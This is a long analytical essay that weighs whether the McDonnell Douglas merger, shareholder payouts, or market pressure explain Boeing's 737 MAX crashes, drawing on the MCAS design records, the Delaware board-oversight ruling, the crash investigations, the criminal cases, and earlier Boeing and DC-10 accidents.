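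Outsourcing that goes badly lowers both measures, though. If the supplier's parts cost more than expected and profit fell to $5 million, RONA would drop to about 8 percent. With a 10 percent charge, economic profit would be minus $1 million. If Boeing's managers had foreseen that the 787 would run $25 billion over budget, it would have been a poor choice by either measure.

The measures can therefore explain why managers found outsourcing attractive, but not why they underestimated its cost. One explanation, from Hart-Smith, is that the cost of helping suppliers was hidden in overhead. In 2009 Boeing bought the South Carolina factory of a struggling 787 supplier, and so took on some of the assets it had tried to avoid owning.

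### Buybacks, dividends and the 737 MAX

The economists William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç argue that Boeing put its shareholders ahead of its aircraft. By their figures, Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends from 2013 to 2019. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and tends to raise the share price. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure used the same figures in its investigation of the 737 MAX.

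Some writers use these totals to explain the aircraft's design. An opinion article in Common Dreams says that Boeing saved $7 billion by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new airliner, and that it spent about the same amount on buybacks every year from 2013 to 2019. Buybacks averaged closer to $6.2 billion a year over that period, but Boeing did later return enough cash to pay for a new airliner several times over.

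Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011 and began the large payouts in 2013, so the $60.5 billion it paid out doesn't show that buybacks caused the decision to launch the plane. Lazonick and Sakinç's account in The American Prospect suggests instead that the 737 MAX helped pay for the buybacks. By the end of 2012, Boeing had more than 2,500 orders for the plane, worth an estimated $140 billion, so it could expect future cash from them before the payouts began.

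Defenders of the argument could point to earlier buybacks. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports Lazonick's estimate that Boeing bought back $61 billion of its shares from 1998 to 2018. Subtracting the $43.1 billion for 2013 to 2019 leaves at least $17.9 billion before 2013, more than the $10 billion that an analyst thought a new airliner would cost. If Boeing had kept this money, its directors might have felt freer to develop one in 2011. But Boeing made most of these purchases before the financial crisis of 2008, and the 787's overruns might have used up the money anyway. The consultant Scott Hamilton told Fortune that the 787 program had "destroyed their product strategy for the next several decades," and he argues that it forced Boeing to re-engine the 737.

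The directors may also have preferred the cheaper aircraft in 2011 because they already hoped to return more cash to shareholders. The dates of the payouts don't rule this out, since the directors could have been planning them when they chose the aircraft. Records of what the directors were told in 2011 about the cost of each option and about future payouts would be better evidence. American Airlines' threat to buy from Airbus gave them a strong reason to choose the quicker option whatever they hoped to do with the cash.

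The buybacks are more relevant to what happened after the launch. Boeing developed, tested and certified the 737 MAX between 2011 and 2017, and from 2013 onward it also bought back shares each year, spending an average of $6.2 billion a year, nearly twice its entire research budget in 2018. If managers refused a test or left a team short of engineers to save money, it wasn't because Boeing lacked cash. But company-wide totals can't show whether managers did either, so that claim still needs evidence from inside the program.

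Boeing followed a national trend in returning profits to shareholders, but the share it returned was unusually large. According to Lazonick's data, as reported in another opinion article in Common Dreams, Boeing spent 81.8 percent of its profits on buybacks from 1998 to 2018, and 121 percent on buybacks and dividends together. A company can pay out more than its profits for a time by borrowing or by using customers' advance payments. Lazonick had earlier calculated that 449 large American companies spent 54 percent of their profits on buybacks and 37 percent on dividends from 2003 to 2012, or 91 percent in total. The comparison with Boeing is rough because the periods differ and a few bad years can inflate a percentage of profits.

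In 1997, the year of the merger, American companies as a whole began spending more on buybacks than on dividends. This supports the market-pressure explanation, because most of those companies had no connection with McDonnell Douglas. Lazonick says that maximizing shareholder value is "built into the structure of these companies," which puts little of the blame on any particular group of managers.

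Some evidence also supports the culture-transfer reading. McDonnell Douglas had been buying back its own shares before the merger, according to the prospectus. Boeing's share count, adjusted for a stock split, rose every year from 1992 to 1996, so any buybacks were smaller than its share issues. Boeing's large buybacks began in 1998, when Stonecipher was its second-in-command. He may have brought the practice with him, but Boeing's directors could also have learned it from almost any other large company.

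### What the Delaware court decided about the board

After the crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, arguing that the directors had failed to oversee the safety of the company's aircraft. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders act on the company's behalf and the company receives any money recovered.

Such suits rarely succeed because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. This standard is named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a later case about Boeing, describes two ways to meet it. Shareholders can show that directors completely failed to set up a system to inform them of important risks, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

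In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers. She found the allegations against the directors strong enough on both grounds. No board committee had specific responsibility for airplane safety, and the risks the audit committee dealt with were mostly financial. The full board set aside no regular time for safety and had no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The shareholders also alleged that the directors treated the Lion Air crash mainly as a legal and public relations problem and did not examine for themselves whether the aircraft was safe.

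Zurn was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to accept the shareholders' well-pleaded allegations as true, draw reasonable inferences in their favor, and decide whether they would then have a case. No witness had testified, and the directors had not yet presented their defense. News reports that the court "found" the board negligent are therefore wrong about both the stage of the case and the legal standard.

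The allegations were nonetheless better supported than ordinary accusations, because the shareholders had used a Delaware law to obtain Boeing's internal records. These included minutes and board papers that did not mention safety. But minutes are incomplete and may omit subjects that directors discussed. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), a law firm's commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, therefore advised boards to document their oversight as well as carry it out.

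The parties settled the case before trial, signing an agreement in November 2021 that the court approved in March 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to reforms that included a board committee on aerospace safety. The settlement does not establish that every allegation was true.

The ruling offers little evidence linking the board's inattention to the merger. Boeing's board already lacked a safety committee in 1996, before the merger, when its four committees covered audit, compensation, finance, and organization and nominations. McDonnell Douglas's directors therefore cannot have removed one. The earlier board may have discussed safety more often in its full meetings, and comparing its minutes with those from the 737 MAX years would be a good test of the popular claim.

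The legal standard also does not measure whether a company builds safe aircraft. In August 2026, Zurn dismissed another suit, over the panel that blew off a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. By then the board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Workers still sent out an aircraft with four bolts missing. If directors can watch closely and miss a fault like that, closer oversight before 2018 might not have uncovered the weakness of relying on a single sensor.

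The directors' conduct between the two crashes is easier to connect with deaths. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 132 days after the Lion Air one. The board already knew that everyone aboard a new Boeing airliner had died when, in December 2018, it raised the dividend by 20 percent and authorized another $20 billion in buybacks. The directors could have asked for an independent opinion on whether the 737 MAX should keep flying, even without understanding flight-control software.

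## What the crash and certification investigations traced

Investigators obtained emails, meeting minutes and test results that can show how people made decisions inside the 737 MAX program, which Boeing's published accounts cannot. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure alone received about 600,000 pages, and its staff interviewed two of the program's top managers. These records are the best evidence on the last two steps of the popular claim, that changed priorities shaped the 737 MAX and that the aircraft's flaws caused the crashes.

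### From a new airplane to new engines

Boeing had been considering a replacement for the 737 since 2005. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran the airliner business, still favored one. He told employees that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that customers did not see the point either.

That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called McNerney with a warning that changed Boeing's plan. On July 20 American ordered 260 jets from Airbus, including 130 with the new engines. It also agreed to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 of a re-engined version that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX on August 30 with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

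Albaugh's support for a new airplane in January is hard to reconcile with the view that an aversion to new airplanes had spread from McDonnell Douglas through Boeing. The analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new airplane $10 billion, but Boeing must have known in January that a new airplane would cost far more. The main change by August was that American had turned to Airbus, which best fits the view that market pressure drove Boeing's decision. A supporter of the culture-transfer view could reply that a bolder Boeing would have started its new airplane years earlier, before Airbus could force a decision, but the crash and certification investigators did not test that idea.

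### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Pilots who move from one version of an aircraft to another need training on the differences, and the FAA decides how much. For the 737 MAX, Boeing wanted no more than Level B training, which pilots can complete without a simulator. Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, told House staff that Level B was a "design objective."

Abandoning this aim would have triggered a discount of $1 million per aircraft in Boeing's contract with Southwest. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. The upper figure is about 13 percent of Aboulafia's estimate for developing the whole aircraft. In July 2014, more than two years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing was also promising other airlines that experienced 737 pilots would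 not need simulator training.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced several decisions to this aim. In February 2013 an engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that a computer can compare with the measured one to catch bad data. The 787 already had it, but managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. That June, employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." The employees decided to present it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed.

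The minutes strongly support the explanation based on incentives, because the people involved wrote down their reason at the time. But they are weak evidence about the merger's role, since any manufacturer would have wanted to please Southwest and the other airlines that wanted to save on training.

Boeing also knew early on that pilots might struggle with a fault in MCAS. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic." The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. House staff found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to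 tell them.

The FAA accepted a similar argument about cost when Boeing asked not to install a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks faults by importance when several occur at once. Such systems had been common on newly certified types since 1982, and the 737 was Boeing's only airliner line without one. House staff thought such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

### The redesign of MCAS in 2016

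On March 30, 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, approved a change that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther at low speed. Boeing made the change to meet an FAA rule on how an aircraft must behave near a stall, not to cut costs. But it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

Within hours of the approval, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

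MCAS still took its readings from one sensor, and Boeing was in effect counting on the pilots as the backup. Indonesia's investigators, quoted in Business Jet Traveler, reported that Boeing considered a single sensor appropriate "based on the incorrect assumptions about flight crew response," and that the design met all certification requirements.

A simple calculation shows how much depended on that assumption. The chance of a crash on any flight is roughly

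chance of a false reading × chance that the crew fails to recover

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in a million flights. If one crew in a thousand fails to recover, MCAS causes one crash in a billion flights. If half of all crews fail, it causes one in two million, which is 500 times the crash rate with an equally reliable sensor.

If MCAS had acted only when two sensors agreed, and the sensors failed independently, it would have activated falsely about once in a trillion flights. In practice, ice or a shared design fault can affect both sensors. Even so, with a second sensor, the aircraft's safety would have depended much less on a guess about how pilots would respond.

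### Warnings from engineers

In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative again raised the danger of faulty readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting the system could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim," with the stabilizer far out of position, which is very similar to what happened on both fatal flights.

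House staff had 600,000 pages to search, and a similar search of almost any aircraft program would probably turn up dismissed concerns. These warnings deserve more weight because they identified weaknesses that later contributed to the crashes.

The findings do not fit the story of accountants overruling engineers very well. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the representative's colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the warning in June 2016. The engineer who thought repeated activation was probably safe gave a mistaken technical opinion. The committee's summary lists faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers ahead of its managers' lack of openness. Cost pressure may have left these people with too little time to think, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, but they don't mention it in their messages.

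Teal's testimony is better evidence of a structural problem. When he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom he supervised. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he told House staff. Teal had an obvious interest in explaining why he had not known, but his description of the reporting lines supports Andrew Hopkins's argument that Boeing's structure kept safety concerns from reaching people with the authority to act on them.

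### How one false reading led to each crash

The refurbished sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings because a Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The mechanic who fitted it in Bali was supposed to check it, but the photographs he gave investigators as proof of his work showed a different aircraft.

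The false reading indicated that the nose was dangerously high, so MCAS moved the stabilizer to push it down. The pilots used their controls to raise it again. MCAS then reset and, because the reading was still wrong, pushed the nose down again. Meanwhile, the pilots were also getting many alerts about airspeed and altitude. They could have cut power to the stabilizer, but they did not know about MCAS or what the previous crew had done.

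The first three safety issues the FAA (2022) listed in its summary of the aircraft review were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the resets that produced repeated commands, and the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer. Fixing any one of them would have given the crews a better chance.

The AOA Disagree alert should have warned the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. It was meant to be standard, but Boeing's software supplier had tied it to an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the fault. After discovering it in August 2017, Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.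 The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

Boeing's silence about the alert is harder to excuse than its mistakes about MCAS, because its employees knew the alert was broken. It is also the clearest breach of the rules. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the committee that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to deliver it in working order once it was part of the approved design.

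On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor began giving false readings soon after takeoff. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the Ethiopian investigation, concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. If so, the sensors in the two crashes failed for unrelated reasons, and MCAS turned both failures into dives. That is strong evidence for the fourth link of the popular claim.

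### The months between the crashes

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on how to respond to the nose-down movements, without naming MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft of its emergency directive but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, after they asked about it.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA nonetheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Boeing also kept trying to limit pilot training. At the end of January 2019 it argued that MCAS should require only Level A training, which is even lighter than Level B. It did not recommend simulator training until January 2020.

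The FAA's Boeing office began reviewing its own certification of MCAS in January 2019. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that this was the FAA's first detailed analysis of MCAS and the first time the agency had a complete picture of how it worked. In a February 8 draft, the FAA wrote that the review "did not reveal any noncompliances," although it questioned some assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Managers still had the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and the FAA never finished it.

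The draft finding complicates the popular claim because, if MCAS complied with the rules, Boeing could have built a dangerous aircraft without breaking them, and part of the fault lies in the rules. But the rules allowed anyone to tell the FAA about the ten-second test, and culture matters most in choices like that.

### Pressure on the schedule and the factory

The program's senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the day the first aircraft would receive electrical power and the day it would fly. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator," though he admitted it also reminded staff of the schedule. Many large projects have something similar, so the clock is weak evidence of unusual pressure.

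In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from tests that check whether changes to the aircraft's electronics have broken anything that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. At about 2,000 working hours a year, the three cuts together would equal a year's work for six or seven people, a tiny saving on a program worth billions. They show that managers were trying to save money on testing, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not connect any of these hours in its findings with the failure to catch the flaws in MCAS.

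Boeing also rewarded people for keeping programs on schedule, which was easy to measure. In January 2016 it gave Teal restricted stock, according to Roll Call's *House committee*, and he told House staff it was in appreciation of his work keeping the program on schedule. He approved the MCAS redesign two months later without knowing the risks, so the stock doesn't explain that decision.

Adam Dickson, an engineer and senior manager who retired in 2018 after 30 years at Boeing, described how such pressure affected candor. Catchpole (2019), in *Boeing’s CEO Says Its Culture Will Fix Its Problems*, reports that toward the end of Dickson's career, Boeing began giving managers specific cost-cutting targets. Dickson said teams that knew they were late kept quiet, hoping another team would have to admit a delay first. He was speaking with hindsight after the crashes. If his dates are right, the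 targets came long after the 1997 merger, which fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on the gradual spread of McDonnell Douglas's outlook.

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory, warned Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, in writing that production pressure was harming quality and that he now hesitated to put his family on a Boeing airplane. When the two met in July, Pierson said that the military would stop production over problems like these. By his account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing continued to increase production after the meeting.

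Boeing delivered the Lion Air aircraft that August, two months after Pierson's email. Its flight-control system began to have intermittent problems 55 days later, including a message about the angle-of-attack system, according to a chronology published by the Senate Commerce Committee. But the sensor that set off MCAS was a refurbished replacement for the one Boeing had installed. Poor work at Renton could still have contributed indirectly to the crash if it caused the earlier faults, because the airline might not otherwise have needed a replacement, but investigators have not shown that it caused them.

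Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults that they dated to the aircraft's production. The NTSB rejected this and said it had given the investigators evidence of the bird strike, which they left out of their final report. No established finding therefore ties the problems Pierson reported to either crash. His warnings are good evidence of pressure in the factory in 2018, but a different part of Boeing had designed MCAS years earlier.

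### How far back each investigation went

Official bodies reached different conclusions largely because they examined different parts of the same history. The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) in June 2019 to examine how the agency had certified the flight controls. The panel consisted of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation regulators.

| Investigation | Published | How far back it traced causes |
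|---|---|---|
| NTSB safety recommendations | September 2019 | Assumptions during certification about how pilots respond to several alerts at once |
| JATR | October 2019 | The FAA's staffing, its knowledge of MCAS and its delegation of work to Boeing |
| Indonesia's final report | October 2019 | Boeing's assumptions while designing MCAS, with later failures in repair, maintenance and training |
| Transportation Department inspector general | June 2020 | The course of certification, including the tasks the FAA delegated |
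| House majority staff | September 2020 | Competition with Airbus in 2011, with the 1997 merger as background |
| Ethiopia's final report | December 2022 | The response of MCAS to a false reading |

The Indonesian investigators spread responsibility most widely. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they listed nine contributing factors and attributed the crash to all of them together. In *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Creedy (2019) puts the design of MCAS first in the sequence the investigators described, followed by the airline's maintenance and the pilots' errors.

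Ethiopia's investigators named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the single probable cause, as Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* recounts. French and American investigators objected that this left out the crew's role. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures Boeing had issued after the Lion Air crash, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The captain had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but the first officer had only 207.

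This dispute matters less to the popular claim than it might seem, because the fourth link requires only that the crash would not have happened without the flaws in MCAS. The NTSB argues that those flaws were not enough to cause the crash without mistakes by the crew, but it agrees that MCAS pushed the nose down. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that manufacturers should first design aircraft without "inadvertent traps" for pilots.

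The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which focused on the FAA, found that too few of the agency's specialists had worked on the 737 MAX and that those who did had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA was not involved enough to properly assess what Boeing proposed, according to AIN (2019). The panel also found signs of undue pressure on authorized representatives, as Boeing's own 2016 survey had. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) adds that Boeing had withheld key information from regulators and pilots. The panel therefore blamed both the FAA and Boeing. The FAA depended on Boeing to explain the aircraft, and Boeing had financial reasons to make MCAS sound minor.

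Only the House staff traced the explanation back to the merger, in about two pages of historical background. None of their five central themes concerns the merger. To support the claim that the merger and the move to Chicago shifted Boeing's focus from engineering to profit, they cited one article, from the news site Quartz, whose headline blamed the merger for the 737 MAX crisis. They also included Stonecipher's 2004 remark and Lazonick's argument that payouts to shareholders may have left too little money for testing. The rest came from unnamed current and former employees who had approached the committee themselves.

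The footnotes to that passage cite no internal Boeing records, but in the chapters on MCAS the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites dated emails and minutes. A reader can trust the committee's account of what Boeing did between 2012 and 2018 without accepting its explanation of why Boeing had become that kind of company.

The committee's senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, did not endorse the report. They said that Democratic staff had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards from there," Roll Call reported. They also pointed out that none of the nonpartisan investigations had found the American certification system fundamentally broken. Their objection is a good reason to be wary of the report's broad conclusions, but it doesn't weaken the evidence in the emails and minutes, which Boeing employees wrote before the first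 crash.

Boeing's managers mostly rejected the idea of a wider problem. Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that the company had made specific mistakes but denied that its culture was at fault. When asked by House staff, Leverkuhn said he considered the development of the 737 MAX a success despite the two crashes.

### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. The charge concerned what the employees told the FAA group that set training requirements, not whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the case later if Boeing met conditions that included a $500 million fund for the victims' families.

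The agreement traced the misconduct no further than those two employees. It stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. This conflicts with the House staff's account of a "culture of concealment," but Boeing negotiated the agreement's wording with prosecutors, so the statement is not an independent finding.

Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion of MCAS and that the company was making him a scapegoat. A federal jury in Fort Worth acquitted him in March 2022. The jury decided only that prosecutors had not proved their case. But his defense resembles the testimony of Teal, who said he knew little about the system he approved. If both accounts are true, important facts about MCAS were not reaching the people who had to explain or approve it.

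In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that more than a dozen relatives and representatives of people killed in the crashes counted as crime victims, because Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed them. The ruling legally links the deception to the deaths, but it does not address where the deception came from.

The case against Boeing then changed course several times, as the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms in December. In May 2025, before trial, prosecutors signed a new agreement not to prosecute. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it without further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash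 victims ask US appeals court*.

Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it can choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 but wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (FlightGlobal).

Some of the families appealed. On March 31, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). A second compensation fund, of $444.5 million, was set to begin paying the victims' families on September 1 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The estate of each of the 346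 people killed is entitled to an equal share, about $1.28 million.

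## Comparisons with earlier Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus

Investigations of the 737 MAX crashes covered a single aircraft program, so they could not show whether Boeing would have made the same mistakes before the 1997 merger, or whether another manufacturer would have made them under the same pressure. If the merger explains the crashes, Boeing's earlier aircraft should have had fewer failures of this kind, and McDonnell Douglas's should have had more.

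### The 737 rudder and the 747 cargo door

On September 8, 1994, USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, flew through the wake of another airliner near Pittsburgh and rolled to the left. It hit the ground 28 seconds later, killing all 132 people on board. The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a valve had jammed in the unit that powers the rudder. When the pilots pressed the right pedal to stop the roll, the rudder swung fully to the left. According to the FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7*, it would have stayed there for as long as they kept pressing, and at their speed the controls on the wings could barely counteract it. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB later gave the same cause for a 1991 crash in Colorado Springs that killed 25 people.

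As with MCAS, the rudder fault moved a control surface on a 737's tail against the pilots' commands, in a way they had no reason to expect. Boeing also blamed the USAir pilots, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Probable Cause*. In one laboratory test, hot fluid entering a very cold unit jammed the valve and reversed the rudder, but Boeing argued that such conditions could not arise in flight. Although the FAA thought nobody had established a definite cause, Boeing redesigned the rudder system.

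Both crashes happened before the merger, though the dispute continued after it. The old Boeing compares better in one respect, because tests during the investigation revealed the jam, whereas Boeing had recorded a test pilot's slow response to an MCAS fault almost six years before the Lion Air crash.

Before the merger, Boeing was also slow to act on a warning about the 747. In March 1987, the forward cargo door of a Pan Am 747 came partly open after takeoff from London. In July 1988, the FAA ordered airlines to reinforce the door's locks with steel but gave them time to do the work. United had scheduled the work on one of its 747s for April 1989. That February, the aircraft lost its cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and the escaping air swept nine passengers out of the cabin. The NTSB named slow corrective action by Boeing and the FAA as a contributing cause, according to the FAA's *Boeing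 747-122*.

The two cases show that the old Boeing could build a dangerous weakness into an airliner and respond slowly to a warning. They can't show how often it did so, because they stand out for their similarity to the 737 MAX.

### Cost cutting and the production breakdown

Boeing was trying to reduce its manufacturing costs well before the merger. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that in May 1995 the company announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs that year, 10 percent of its workforce, while trying to lower those costs by 25 percent over five years. In April 1996, eight months before the companies announced the merger, Frank Shrontz, then chief executive, told The Seattle Times that he wished he had started "cultural change" earlier (*The Shrontz Years*, 1996).

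Shrontz's remark shows that a chief executive with no ties to McDonnell Douglas thought Boeing's culture had to change, partly because of costs. He was talking mostly about production, so the remark does not show that Boeing had begun to put shareholders ahead of engineering. Nor does it show whether engineers were already complaining about cost and schedule.

The causes of the October 1997 production breakdown also predated the merger. Boeing announced increases in output in March 1996, December 1996 and May 1997, according to Norris, a journalist at Flight International. It planned to raise 737 production from seven a month to 24. Useem reported that Ron Woodard, who ran the airliner business, wanted 67 percent of the market and discounted aircraft deeply to get it.

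Boeing did not have the parts or workers to build all its aircraft. Suppliers could not speed up quickly enough, so workers skipped jobs and did them later, which could cost five times as much, according to Time's *Is Boeing out of its spin?*. On October 3, 1997, Boeing stopped the 747 line for 20 working days and kept new 737s out of final assembly for 25 (Boeing, 1997). Its monthly output had risen from 18 aircraft to 40 in 18 months. It soon announced charges of about $1.6 billion for the third quarter.

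Stonecipher had been at Boeing for only two months when production broke down, so he can't have caused it. The breakdown may have increased his influence more than the merger agreement did, because Boeing would have had less reason to listen to him if production had been smooth and profits rising. After Wall Street analysts berated Condit in August 1998, Stonecipher warned the airliner managers that someone else would be running the business if they did not improve. Within weeks he was urging Condit to act, and Condit replaced Woodard.

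### The aircraft that went well

The 777, which entered service in 1995, is the usual example of what the old Boeing could do. Condit led its development while Shrontz, who described himself to the Stanford Graduate School of Business as a "quiet, legal type," ran the company. Airlines had been free to compete on fares since 1978, and Airbus was selling the rival A330. By the end of 2024 airlines had lost four 777s, or 0.24 per million departures, compared with 0.38 for the A330, according to Boeing's *2024 Statistical Summary*. Boeing thus developed a successful new airliner despite deregulation, competition from Airbus and a lawyer as chief executive. However, it still had about 70 percent of the market when it began the 777, and could more easily take the risk.

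The 737 Next Generation is a closer comparison to the 737 MAX. It too was an update of the 737 that competed with the A320, and Boeing developed it mostly before the merger. During flight tests in 1997, Boeing found that the horizontal stabilizer was too flexible and vibrated. Boeing stiffened it and accepted a delay in certification, although airlines were already waiting for late aircraft. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing expanded MCAS without repeating the system's failure analysis.

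The contrast is suggestive, but the danger of a failed sensor is harder to discover than a vibration that a test pilot can feel, because someone has to think to look for it. The account of the stabilizer also comes from Boeing's own announcement. Between the two programs, Boeing acquired McDonnell Douglas, adopted shareholder targets and hired new leaders, and the FAA introduced the ODA. Comparing the two aircraft can't separate the effects of these changes.

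### The DC-10 and the two halves of McDonnell Douglas

McDonnell Douglas had its own, worse precedent in the DC-10. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure below the cabin collapsed the floor and damaged the control cables running through it, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB asked for a door that could not appear locked when it was unlocked, and for measures to protect the floor. The FAA drafted a mandatory order to fix the door but never issued it. Instead, it accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to send airlines service bulletins, which did not make the changes compulsory.

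Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned his managers in a memo that more doors would open and that airlines would probably lose aircraft. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* describes the warning, which Convair did not pass on to McDonnell Douglas. On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door after leaving Paris. All 346 people on board died, the same number as in the two 737 MAX crashes. McDonnell Douglas's records showed the door had a support plate to prevent this, but investigators found that nobody had installed it.

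The FAA's account links the missing order to a sales contest between McDonnell Douglas, Boeing and Lockheed, in which a public safety problem could have led to lost sales. This resembles the MCAS case more than anything in Boeing's earlier history does, because in both cases a manufacturer with a commercial motive asked the regulator for lighter treatment and got it.

It is harder to explain how that habit could have reached the 737 MAX. Stonecipher was at General Electric in 1974 and joined McDonnell Douglas 20 years later. The DC-10 came from the Douglas side of the company, in California, and Boeing closed most of the old Douglas production lines after the merger. The managers who rose at Boeing, such as Stonecipher and Mike Sears, came from McDonnell Douglas's headquarters and military business in St. Louis.

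McDonnell Douglas was itself formed by a merger in 1967, which combined McDonnell's military business with Douglas's airliner business. *Lewis Could Have Made McDonnell Douglas the World's Leader In Aerospace* (Thomas, 2023) calls that merger "an utter disaster" and blames decisions by the founder, James McDonnell. Aviation Week's opinion article *Will Boeing Become The Next McDonnell Douglas?* says McDonnell's managers put military programs first and would not invest enough to keep the airliners competitive. After the DC-10, the company stretched, shrank and re-engined its existing airliners and launched no new design.

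The McDonnell and Douglas halves of McDonnell Douglas probably did not share one culture. An anonymous reader's comment on *If Boeing Had Taken a Different Path* (2019), a post on the airline industry blog Cranky Flier, describes them as very separate companies through the mid-1980s. The comment is weak evidence, but Hart-Smith's career also suggests this. He came from the Douglas side and warned Boeing not to copy the outsourcing that he thought had ruined Douglas.

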